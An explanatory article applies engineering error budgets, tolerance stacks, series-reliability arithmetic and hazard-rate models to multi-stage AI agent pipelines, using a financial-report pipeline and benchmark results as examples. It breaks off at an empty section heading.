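# Error Budgets and Tolerance Stacking in Chained AI Agent Pipelines

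## Chained agents, error budgets and how engineers add up tolerances

A chained agent pipeline is a software system in which several AI agents work on one task in a fixed order, each building on the previous agent's output. The agents run on large language models, which produce text and can also search, calculate and operate other software. Each agent makes some mistakes, and the person who ordered the work usually sees only the final result.

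Machine builders have long faced a similar problem. No factory makes a part exactly to size, so designers give each part a tolerance, which is how far it may deviate from its intended size. They also set an error budget, the total error allowed in the finished machine, and divide it among the parts. To relate the two, they calculate a tolerance stack, the combined effect of the parts' deviations on the assembled machine. People who build agent pipelines have begun to borrow these terms. How much of the arithmetic also applies depends on what kinds of errors agents make and how those errors pass from one agent to the next.

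### A pipeline that writes financial reports

Suppose an investment firm sets up four agents to write a short quarterly report on each of 400 manufacturers. The researcher finds each company's filings and copies the revenue, costs and debt. The analyst computes margins and growth rates from those figures and notes what has changed. The writer turns the notes into prose. The reviewer reads the draft, corrects what looks wrong and releases the report.

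*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes an agent, which decides what to do next as it goes, from a workflow, which is a predefined chain of language-model tasks. The firm's system combines the two. Its four steps run in a fixed order, but the researcher agent chooses which documents to open.

A *step* is one action or model call, such as a search, a copied figure or a computed ratio. It is the smallest unit scored as correct or incorrect. A *stage* is a part of the pipeline with its own role and prompt, and may take one step or many. The researcher might need thirty steps for a single company and the reviewer five. A *handoff* is the message or file that one stage passes to the next, such as the researcher's table of figures.

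*End-to-end success* is the share of whole runs whose final result is acceptable, so measuring it requires a written definition of "acceptable". The firm might require every figure to lie within 1% of the filing and every statement about the company to be true. A *component evaluation* tests one stage, model or tool by itself, usually on clean inputs. The firm could give the analyst 200 correct tables and count the correct ratios. A score of 97% on that test would not show how the analyst handles a table in which the researcher has put last year's debt in this year's column.

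*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found that when a pipeline lacked clear roles and checks, errors compounded across its stages and accuracy fell below that of a single competent model. The vast majority of unrecoverable failures in the study began with a flawed plan in the first stage.

### Two meanings of "error budget"

In precision engineering, an error budget is an amount of deviation, measured in microns or thousandths of an inch. Frey's *Error Budgeting* describes it as a tool for predicting and managing variability. The engineer lists the sources of error, such as parts that bend or expand with heat, traces each one through the machine to the tool or workpiece, and combines the effects there.

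In *FUNdaMENTALS of Design Error Budgets*, Slocum (2012) divides a total allowed error of 10 microns across a machine with three moving axes. He allows for four types of error (geometry, heat, load and the cutting or printing process). With equal weights, each type gets 2.5 microns, or 0.833 per axis. Within an axis, the bearings, structure, actuator and sensor each get 0.198 microns, and the cables get 0.040. The weights reflect how hard the designer expects each limit to be to meet. In *Deterministic Design of Machines using Error Budget Methods*, Slocum (2017) acknowledges that they come from experience or an educated guess, and compares the finished table to a shopping list.

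Site reliability engineering, which Google developed for running large online services, also uses the term "error budget", but for a rate of failure. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes how product managers choose a service-level objective (SLO), such as answering 99.999% of a quarter's queries successfully. The error budget is the remaining 0.001% of queries, so an incident that fails 0.0002% of the quarter's queries uses up a fifth of it. Developers may release new versions as long as some budget remains. When it runs out, releases stop for a while and the effort goes into testing and repair. Google wanted an agreed number partly so that developers, who want to ship, and operators, who want stability, would not have to haggle.

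Applied to the financial reports, an objective of 95% acceptable reports would allow the firm 20 bad ones a quarter. A faulty update to the researcher that spoils eight would spend 40% of the budget. *The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes the same thing for company agents in general, with the formula

B = (1 − SLO) × number of decisions

and charges hallucinated actions, breaches of scope and policy, and cost overruns to the budget alongside ordinary failures. As the budget shrinks, the agents lose autonomy and people review more of their work. Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, a software package in public preview, offers SLOs and error budgets for agents ready-made.

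A machine designer divides the error budget, in microns, among the machine's components before it is built. A service's error budget resets each quarter and covers the service as a whole, with no division among its components. It also depends on someone counting the failures. Google can extend its method from web requests to batch jobs because most batch jobs have units of work that clearly succeed or fail. An agent that copies the wrong year's debt still returns a tidy table, so until someone grades the reports, the firm doesn't know whether it has had three failures or 30 against its budget of 20.

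### Adding up deviations

Picture nine metal plates lying on top of one another in a slot, with a design that calls for a small gap above them. The gap equals the height of the slot minus the nine thicknesses. Scholz (1995), in *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods*, a critical review written at Boeing, puts the general case as

A = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₙXₙ

A is the dimension that decides whether the assembly works, which here is the gap. The X's are the dimensions of the parts, and each coefficient a is a sensitivity, meaning how far A moves when that part is off by one unit. For the plates, every sensitivity is −1 because extra thickness in a plate narrows the gap by the same amount.

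Other machines have less convenient sensitivities. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, NASA built a gauge to measure the joints of the redesigned rocket motors. *Accuracy Analysis of the Space Shuttle Solid Rocket Motor Profile Measuring Device* (Estler, 1989) sets out its error budget. One of the gauge's sensors sat up to 8 inches out of line with the movement it measured, and the error from any tilt was proportional to that offset. At 8 inches, a tilt of 5 arc-seconds in a sliding part caused an error of 200 microinches (millionths of an inch) in the measured radius.

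The cautious way to add up tolerances is to assume that every part sits at its limit, in whichever direction does most harm:

worst case = |a₁|T₁ + |a₂|T₂ + … + |aₙ|Tₙ

where T is each part's tolerance. If all parts are within tolerance and this sum is within what the assembly can take, every assembly fits with mathematical certainty. The certainty is expensive. In an example of Scholz's the assembly can take 0.004 inches, so each of nine parts would have to be good to 0.00044.

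Such a pile-up hardly ever happens unless somebody picks out the worst parts on purpose. If the deviations are random and independent, some plates come out thick and others thin, and the errors partly cancel. What adds up then is the variance, the square of the typical spread, and the stack becomes

root-sum-square = √(a₁²T₁² + a₂²T₂² + … + aₙ²Tₙ²)

By convention, a tolerance equals three standard deviations, which covers 99.73% of parts when sizes are normally distributed and centred on the intended value. The combined tolerance then covers 99.73% of assemblies. By accepting that 0.27% will fail, the designer of the nine-part assembly can relax each part's tolerance from 0.00044 to 0.0013 inches.

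Now give each of the nine plates a tolerance of 1, in hundredths of a millimetre. The worst case is 9 and the root-sum-square is √9, or 3. That factor of three between the answers comes entirely from the assumption that the plates vary independently. If every pair of plates has a correlation r, and each plate a spread s, the variance of the total is

n · s² · (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula adds n variances of s² and n(n − 1) shared terms of r·s². With nine plates, a spread of 1 and a correlation of 0.25, the sum is 27, and its square root is about 5.2. The same scaling applies whether 1 stands for one standard deviation or three.

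A shared bias adds up in full. If a worn tool makes every plate 0.5 too thick, the whole stack is always 4.5 too thick. With random variation still at 3, the stack can be off by 7.5. Scholz gets a smaller total because a biased plate must still stay within its tolerance, which leaves each plate only 0.5 for random variation. The total is then 4.5 plus 1.5, or 6.

| Number of parts | Worst case | Root-sum-square, independent | Root-sum-square, correlation 0.25 | Offset from a shared bias of 0.5 |
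|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| 36 | 36 | 6 | 18.7 | 18 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 50.7 | 50 |

A correlation of 0.25 hardly matters in a chain of four, but in a chain of a hundred it makes the spread in the stack's total thickness about five times as large. To see why, split each plate's deviation into an individual piece and a piece common to all the plates. At a correlation of 0.25, the common piece has half the spread of the plate's whole deviation. As the chain grows, the individual pieces partly cancel while the common piece adds up in full, which is also why the last two columns of the table are so close. A bias pushes every assembly the same way, so an engineer can measure it once and correct for it, but a common piece that changes from one assembly to the next makes some stacks much too thick and others much too thin.

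Engineers rarely know how errors are correlated, and some use the average of the plain sum and the root-sum-square. Slocum designs to this average because he thinks errors seldom all add together, but the total is also seldom as low as the root-sum-square. Estler did much the same with the NASA gauge. His twelve sources of calibration error came to 1,275 microinches by plain addition and 129 by a statistical formula, which gives less than a plain root-sum-square because it converts full ranges into typical errors. He used the average, 702. He wrote that no rigorously correct rule is known for mechanical systems, because nobody knows the correlations in advance, and that ignoring them tends to make the total too low.

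For the nine plates, splitting the difference gives 6. Scholz's method gives the same answer for a bias of half the tolerance, as does the correlation formula at r = 0.375. So the engineers' rule of thumb amounts to a fairly substantial guess about dependence, even though it has no correlation term.

### What the calculation takes for granted

These calculations require deviations that can be quantified, an equation for combining them, a stable process that makes the parts, and some knowledge of how the parts depend on one another. Some figures in the financial report meet all these conditions, so their tolerances can be stacked in the same way as those of metal parts. Suppose the analyst estimates operating profit as revenue times margin. If the revenue figure may be off by 2% and the margin by 3% of its value, the profit may be off by about 5% in the worst case and by 3.6% by root-sum-square.

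The equation can't be applied when the work is prose, because nobody can write down how a slightly overconfident phrase in the researcher's notes affects what a reader concludes from the finished report. Mechanical engineers have a milder version of this problem. Scholz gives the example of a drilled hole's distance from its intended centre. At zero error that distance has no defined slope, so there is no sensitivity to put into the formula.

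Statistical tolerancing depends on stability, because a factory measures a sample of parts and relies on the rest being similar. An agent's error rate varies with the task. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, introduced an error in 11% of the plans it wrote for one dataset, 29% for another and 40% for a third. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but an error rate measured on large manufacturers with clean filings still may not hold for small ones with messy filings. The firm may also switch to a new model between one quarter and the next, which is like a factory replacing the machine that makes the parts.

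Independence is probably the hardest condition for a pipeline to meet. Scholz regards it as the most essential cornerstone of the statistical method. He considers it reasonable when parts come from different manufacturing processes, but doubtful when several come from the same process or when heat makes them all expand together. The firm's four agents may well run on one model, which would make them like parts from the same process. If that model misreads an accounting term, the researcher will copy the wrong line, the analyst will see nothing odd in it and the reviewer will let it through. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Using four different models would help, but each stage would still be reading what the previous one wrote.

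Scholz reports that even in factories, results from the statistical method are usually not quite as good as advertised, and that more assemblies failed than the formula predicted. One remedy in his review is a safety factor of 1.5, which Bender proposed in 1962. It corrects for the optimism of production operators, who usually named about two thirds of the true spread when asked what limits they could hold. Seoul National University's *Error Budget* lecture adds that the individual errors should have physical causes that people can identify, measure and control. Machine designers can normally meet this condition, but nobody can yet identify such a cause when a model occasionally misreads a table.

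### Errors with a size and errors without one

Rounding revenue of 4.23 billion to 4.2 billion is a graded deviation, an error whose size can be measured. Reporting on the wrong company is an error without a size, because the researcher has either the right filing or the wrong one.

Applying a tolerance turns a measured error into a pass/fail result. Michel Baudin notes on his manufacturing blog (2023) that such a result carries less information than the measurement. If the firm rejects any figure more than 1% off and records only passes and failures, the record doesn't show whether the accepted figures were nearly perfect or nearly rejected. Scholz notes that it is much harder to draw conclusions about a whole population of parts from go/no-go samples than from measurements.

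Errors that ruin a report also add up differently from graded deviations. Graded deviations can cancel, because one figure that is too high may offset another that is too low. But if a report covers the wrong company, also picking the wrong year doesn't correct it. Suppose each of the four stages ruins 5% of reports. If no two stages ruin the same report, 20% are bad. If the stages fail independently, their success rates multiply, and 18.5% are bad. Taking the root-sum-square of the four rates would give 10%, which is unjustified because these errors don't cancel.

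Correlated deviations make a tolerance stack larger, but correlated failures in a chain of right-or-wrong steps reduce the share of bad reports if each stage's own failure rate stays fixed. This is because more of the failures fall on the same reports. If all four stages failed on the same difficult companies and no others, only 5% of the reports would be bad.

Some numerical errors are too large to include in a tolerance stack. An analyst agent that mistakes thousands for millions is off by a factor of a thousand. The root-sum-square method works for parts whose sizes don't follow the normal curve, but only if no single part's variation far outweighs the others', as a thousandfold error would. It makes more sense to count such an error as a failure and use the stack for rounding, estimates and other errors of ordinary size.

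### How far anyone has applied this to agents

Hardly anyone has applied tolerance stacking to agents by name, and no research paper appears to have done so. A consultant's essay, The Shift's *Three Handoffs at Ninety Is Seventy-Three*, does mention "stacking tolerances you never named". It describes a services firm whose three agents researched sales leads, judged whether they were suitable and wrote to them. Each agent was about 90% right, and prospects received emails about problems they did not have. The essay calculates overall accuracy as 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, which treats every step as right or wrong. The calculation leaves out how large each error is, how much it affects the final result and whether errors cancel out. The essay's error budget is also muddled, because it aims for 95% accuracy at the end but allows a loss of only 2%. It therefore requires about 99.3% from each step,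 when about 98.3% would be enough.

Research papers do divide error budgets among language-model stages, though under other names and, again, for outputs that are either right or wrong. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) covers cascades, in which a question passes from model to model until the system accepts an answer. Because the system can accept only one stage's answer to each question, the wrong answers accepted at each stage add up exactly to the total, and each stage can have its own share of the permitted risk. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) divides an allowed chance of failure among reasoning stages in proportion to their number of steps.

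*QUIVER* (2026) comes closest to a real tolerance stack. It measures sensitivities between the stages of AI pipelines, as the ratio of the change in a later stage's output to the change in an earlier stage's output. A connection with a ratio above 1 is an amplifier, and one with a ratio below 1 is an absorber. In 1,500 recorded runs of one system, changes in the output of the rewriter stage reached the planner at about 0.30 times their original size and the discovery stage at 1.13 times. Multiplying the ratios along a path predicted the effect across several stages to within about 4%. Between the rewriter and the final composer, for example, the product was 0.356 and the measured value was 0.366.

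Products of this kind could serve as the coefficients in Scholz's equation. If each later stage of the financial pipeline halved the deviation it received, an error by the researcher would reach the finished report at an eighth of its original size. If each stage enlarged the deviation by a fifth, the error would end up 1.7 times as large. The earliest stage's coefficient is the most sensitive to whether the connections amplify or absorb deviations, because its errors pass through the most connections.

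A single coefficient can mislead, however. On the connection from the rewriter to the discovery stage, the average ratio was 1.13 but the median was 0.65, so the typical change shrank while a minority grew considerably. The size of a change between two texts also has no sign, like a drilled hole's distance from its intended centre. Without a sign, we can't tell whether two changes of equal size cancel or reinforce each other, so the root-sum-square loses its justification. A change also isn't the same as an error, since a harmless rewording can alter a paragraph more than a misplaced decimal point does.

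## The success rate of a chain of steps

A tolerance stack is for errors that have a size. When each step is simply right or wrong, and one wrong step spoils the result, the chances of success multiply:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the chance that the first step is right, p₂ is the chance that the second is right given that the first was, and so on up to step n. This version holds for any chain in which every step has to be right. The shorter version that people usually quote needs two more assumptions: a step's chances don't depend on how the earlier steps went, and every step has the same chance p. Then

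P(success) = pⁿ

Ten steps at 95% each give 0.95¹⁰, or 60%.

Reliability engineers call such a chain a series system because, like a string of lamps wired in series, it fails when any one part fails. Many of them call the multiplication rule Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a German engineer who worked on the V-1 flying bomb in the Second World War.

Critics of language models have applied the same arithmetic to the models' output. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one based on the ones before it. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong et al., 2025) traces the familiar form of the argument to a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. In this argument, each token has a chance e of being wrong, so a text of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. At an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100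 tokens would be entirely correct only 37% of the time.

Read backwards, the formula gives the reliability that each step needs:

| End-to-end success wanted | Each of 10 steps | Each of 100 steps | Each of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.3% | 99.31% | 99.931% |
| 90% | 98.95% | 99.895% | 99.9895% |
| 95% | 99.49% | 99.949% | 99.9949% |
| 99% | 99.90% | 99.990% | 99.9990% |

When failure rates are small, the failure rate allowed for each step is approximately the rate allowed for the whole chain divided by the number of steps. If the four agents in the financial pipeline take 50 steps per company and the firm wants 95% of reports to be acceptable, each step can fail about once in a thousand times.

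The product rule also treats every error as final, but an agent often notices that a search has failed and tries again. Software engineers had already met this problem in programs that loop and branch, and some modelled a program as a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) fits such chains to agent logs. The states are activities such as planning or reading a tool's result, and every run eventually ends in success or failure. The product rule is the special case in which an agent passes through the states in a fixed order and never goes back. On seven simulated agent systems, a chain fitted to half of the runs predicted the success curve of the other half to within about 5 percentage points. Tran-Truong and Le have not yet tried the method on logs from the main agent benchmarks.

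### Uneven difficulty

Suppose 90% of the firm's companies file clean accounts, on which the agents get 99% of steps right, and 10% file messy ones, on which they get 59% right. The agents still get 95% of steps right on average. Over ten steps, they succeed with 90.4% of the clean companies and 0.5% of the messy ones, so 81% of all runs succeed, compared with the 60% that the product rule gives. Over a hundred steps, 33% of runs succeed, which is more than fifty times the 0.6% that the rule gives.

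As with stages that all fail on the same companies, most of the errors now fall on the same few runs. Whenever difficulty varies from task to task in this way, raising the average step rate to the power n gives too low an answer. (The function pⁿ curves upwards, so the average of the powers exceeds the power of the average.)

Varying difficulty within a task has the opposite effect. If every company has nine steps with a 99% success rate and one with a 59% rate, the average is again 95%, but only 54% of runs succeed. Two pipelines with the same average step success rate can therefore complete 81% and 54% of their runs. To know which figure applies, the firm has to know whether its hard steps are concentrated in a few companies or occur in all of them.

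A mixture of clean and messy companies also changes the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. The rate falls from 5% at the first step to 1.3% at the sixth and about 1% at the tenth, because most runs on messy companies fail early and the remaining runs are increasingly on clean companies. The risk on each company is the same at step ten as at step one, though someone who saw only the overall rates might think that the agents become more careful as they work.

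### Steps that matter more than others

Arbuzov and colleagues think LeCun's argument fails because most tokens carry hardly any risk. In "the capital of France is Paris", the word "is" follows from grammar, while "Paris" depends on a fact. They call the tokens that depend on distant context or knowledge key tokens and give them an error rate of their own:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵐ × (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

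where m is the number of key tokens among n. If e_other is close to zero, only m matters, and the fate of long texts depends on how quickly m grows.

If a text of 100 tokens has ten key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the model never gets the others wrong, the text is correct 90% of the time. For a text a hundred times as long, the success rate depends on how the number of key tokens grows. If it grows in proportion to length, there are 1,000 key tokens and the success rate falls to 0.004%. If it grows with the square root of length, there are 100 and the rate is 37%. If it grows with the logarithm of length, there are 20 and the rate is 82%. If it stays at ten because the longer text needs no further decisions, the rate remains 90%.

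The evidence that the number of key tokens grows slowly is thin. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended noticeably on distant context. But if that share is fixed, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, which still gives exponential decay, only slower. They offer slower growth as a hypothesis and support it with systems that compress a model's context by 99% and lose less than 1.5% in accuracy. That result concerns how much text a model needs to read rather than how many of its own decisions have to be right. They acknowledge that nobody has measured m and the two error rates on a single benchmark.

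The argument is still a good reason to be careful about what counts as a step in a pipeline. Of the researcher agent's 30 steps on a company, 25 might be searches and page views that it can repeat harmlessly. The other five determine the company, the year and the three figures. If each essential step has a 99% chance of success, the agent would succeed 74% of the time with 30 essential steps and 95% of the time with five.

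### From steps to hours

People rarely agree on how to count the steps in a long task, so researchers often measure its length by how long a person takes to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, explains the best-known measure of this kind. METR times skilled people on software tasks and runs AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that METR predicts the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The agent usually works several times faster than people do on these tasks.

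METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. By the same reasoning, the firm's 400 reports are 400 short chains, not one long chain.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's early results looked much like radioactive decay. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate for every minute of human time. Its 50% horizon h is then a half-life, and the chance of finishing a task of length t is

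S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The formula also gives horizons for higher success rates. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine in the required success rate divides the horizon by about ten.

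Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord's formula puts its 80% horizon at 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. Ord considered that close enough given the noise, and thought his one-parameter curve fitted about as well as METR's two-parameter curve. People did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, from which the formula predicts 6% at twelve hours, but their actual success rate at that length was more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes. He also noted that mixing easy and hard tasks would make the hazard rate appear to fall even if it were constant within every task.

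In early 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change over time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᶜ)

The scale s sets how long the agent typically lasts, and the shape c sets how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if c = 1, falls if c is below 1, and rises if c is above 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reported that c was significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. He gave up his earlier hypothesis and concluded that agents' hazard rates probably fall during a task.

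| Length of task, relative to the 50% horizon | Success at constant hazard | Success at Weibull shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| One tenth | 93.3% | 84% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 25% | 35% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% |

Compared with a constant hazard, a falling hazard predicts more success on very long tasks and less on short ones, because failures are concentrated early. Ord acknowledged that the data did not clearly favour one curve. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but its 99% horizon is twenty times as long. He called horizons at that level deeply uncertain.

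### Zhao's two-run test

The clean and messy companies showed how a constant hazard on every task can look like a falling one in the totals. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves how far the ambiguity goes. METR's curve has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b is its steepness. For any steepness up to 1, a suitable mixture of tasks with constant hazards produces exactly the same curve. Zhao then considers a wider model, in which all tasks share one Weibull shape but each has its own multiplier for difficulty. Any shape equal to b or greater can produce the curve. At a steepness of 0.8, for example, the hazard within each task might be falling (shape 0.8), constant (shape 1) or rising (shape 2), and even perfect data on the curve would not separate them.

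A Weibull shape fitted to such data is therefore only a lower limit on the shape within a task. Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards but different difficulties, and fitted a single Weibull curve to the results. The fitted shape was 0.53, below the 0.6 that had changed Ord's mind.

Running each task more than once shows how the hazard changes over the course of a task. If the total risk over a task is H, one run succeeds with probability e^(−H), and two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2H). That is also the chance of succeeding once at a task with twice the total risk. If the hazard is constant, this riskier task is exactly twice as long. If the hazard rises, the task is less than twice as long, because the added minutes are riskier than average, and if the hazard falls, it is more than twice as long.

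The test plots single successes and double successes against task length and measures the horizontal distance between the two curves in doublings of task length. In Zhao's model that distance equals 1 divided by the shape. Suppose the steepness is 0.8 and one run succeeds half the time. Both runs succeed 33% of the time if the shape is 0.8, 36% if it is 1 and 43% if it is 2. These differences in success rate are small, so the test needs many tasks.

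Zhao applied it to METR's two public sets of runs, which cover 170 and 228 tasks and have 155 in common. Runs that METR launched together might also fail together, for instance because of a shared server, and that would look like a rising hazard, so Zhao made a separate comparison using only pairs of runs from different batches. In the older set, the distance was between 0.24 and 0.43 doublings for the five strongest models, and all five 95% confidence intervals lay below one doubling, which suggests that the hazard rises during a task. In the newer set, the intervals lay below one for three of the five models that had enough data. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks that METR had timed with real people, none of the ten intervals lay below one.

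Clear evidence of a falling hazard would require an interval entirely above one doubling, and the main analyses produced none. Zhao says the analyses failed to detect a falling hazard, but one could still exist.

The signs of a rising hazard depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. Runs from different batches must be independent, the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and METR's curve must have the right form. Interpreting the result as a rising hazard also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR never observed one task at two lengths, so the result may only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs.

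*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives some reason to doubt the measure of task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems barely increased between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Zhao suggests avoiding this problem by cutting a task off at several points and running each version repeatedly. If the hazard does rise, one possible cause is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors after seeing its own earlier ones.

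Meanwhile, the horizons have become much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

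A pipeline normally needs a success rate well above 50%, and the task length that allows this depends heavily on the choice of curve. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, a constant hazard would allow tasks of about two hours at 95% success, while a Weibull shape of 0.6 would allow 21 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A firm that wants to know how often an agent succeeds at 20-minute jobs is therefore better off testing it on such jobs than extrapolating from a published horizon.

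### Running the same task twenty times

Zhao's test relies on some tasks being harder than others, which repeated runs show directly. The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all k attempts. If every task had the same success rate p and the attempts were independent, pass^k would equal pᵏ.

The formula pᵏ has the same form as the product rule for a chain, but here k counts separate attempts at a task rather than steps within one run. Each attempt starts from the same clean state and receives nothing from the others, while each step in a chain has to work with whatever the previous step left. Comparing pass^k with pᵏ therefore shows how much success rates differ between tasks, but not how errors carry through a run.

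*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a test with 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to an application. A program checks the databases afterwards for missing, wrong or unwanted changes. Each model attempted every task twenty times.

| Model | Single attempts passed | Tasks passed 20 out of 20 | Tasks never passed | Tasks with mixed results |
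|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 408 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 54 | 415 |

If GPT-6 Astra had the same 58.31% chance on every task, its chance of passing a given task twenty times in a row would be about 1 in 48,000, and it would probably not do so on any of the 507 tasks. It actually did so on 231 of them, or 45.6%. Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 46.89% because they raise each task's measured success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 passes out of 20 still adds a little. On three quarters of the tasks, all of its attempts had the same outcome.

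Kimi-K3 passed almost as many individual attempts as Astra, but it passed fewer than a third as many tasks on all twenty attempts. Its failures are spread across most of the tasks, while Astra's are concentrated in a smaller number. Astra would be much easier to work with for a company that can send difficult cases to its staff. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 tasks at least once, so repeated attempts would improve its results more, provided that there is a way to identify the successful ones. Voting among Astra's attempts would not help with the 147 tasks it never passed.

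Other tests show the same clustering. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), Astra operated a desktop computer on 50 tasks, five times each, and passed 87.2% of the attempts. If every task had the same success rate, Astra would have passed about 25 tasks all five times. It actually did so on 42, and it never passed six. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet model passed 19.3% of single attempts on 87 tasks. It passed 12 tasks, or 13.8%, all five times, where a uniform rate would predict practically none. METR found a similar division among tasks about as long as GPT-5's time horizon of a little over two hours. The agent always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

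Small numbers of attempts can make the division look sharper than it is. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that measured success rates vary partly because tasks differ and partly by chance. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task will pass all of five attempts 59% of the time. Even after twenty passes in a row, the true rate could be as low as 86% at the usual 95% confidence level. The amount of variation is also hard to estimate. In the Claude Sonnet tests, 25% of tasks had varying results in one round of repeats and 46% in another with the same settings, although the second round used only 50 of the original tasks.

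None of this can explain how a uniform success rate would produce Astra's 231 perfect scores, so a single average is a poor basis for predicting how often a chain will succeed. Suppose four stages each succeed on 58% of cases, with the same split between easy and hard cases as Astra had on Thinkingbox. The whole chain would succeed about 12% of the time if different cases are hard for each stage, but at least 45% of the time if the same cases are easy for all four. The four averages are the same either way, so the firm would have to record each stage's results for each company to find out which estimate is closer to the truth.

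## How one error makes later errors more likely

The short form of the product rule assumes that a step's chance of success doesn't depend on how the earlier steps went. That is doubtful for a language model, because it bases new output partly on its earlier output. The earlier output, including any mistakes, stays in the model's context, which is all the text it can use at a given call.

If the researcher agent copies the wrong revenue figure, the analyst will compute a wrong margin from it, even if its arithmetic is correct. But a mistake may also lower the quality of later work that doesn't use it. A likely cause of this effect, called self-conditioning, is that training teaches a model to continue a text in a probable way, and the probable continuation of a text full of mistakes may well contain more of them. Where self-conditioning occurs, a 98% success rate per step may hold only for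 runs that have gone well so far.

### A bound from imitation learning

Robotics researchers met the problem before language models became common. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions, for instance at the wheel of a car in a racing game. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound until their cost grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

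J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost over T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. The learner's error rate ε is its chance of departing from the expert's choice, measured only in situations the expert encounters. If a car drifts onto the grass, its view may not appear in any of the expert's drives, so ε doesn't describe how the learner behaves there. In the worst case, the learner doesn't recover for the rest of the run. It has T chances to make such an error, and each error can affect up to T steps, which is why T is squared.

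With 50 steps and an ε of 0.1%, a learner whose mistakes are independent would average 0.05 mistakes per run. A learner that gets every step wrong after its first mistake would average about 1.25, and the bound is 2.5.

The bound is tight because some tasks do produce quadratic growth. It becomes linear, uTε, if the error rate ε is measured in situations that the learner itself gets into and no single mistake adds more than u to the total cost. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps of any mistake, u is small. Ross and colleagues therefore let the learner act, recorded what the expert would have done in each situation the learner reached, and added those examples to the training data.

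The firm tested its analyst on 200 correct tables, so the test covers only situations that a faultless researcher would create. An ε measured on the expert's drives has the same limit.

Training can do better than the worst case. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, the usual training objective for language models. They proved that the learner's shortfall grows only in proportion to task length if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner uses one policy throughout that can match the expert. When the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth can be unavoidable without a condition much like recoverability.

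### The running-sum experiment

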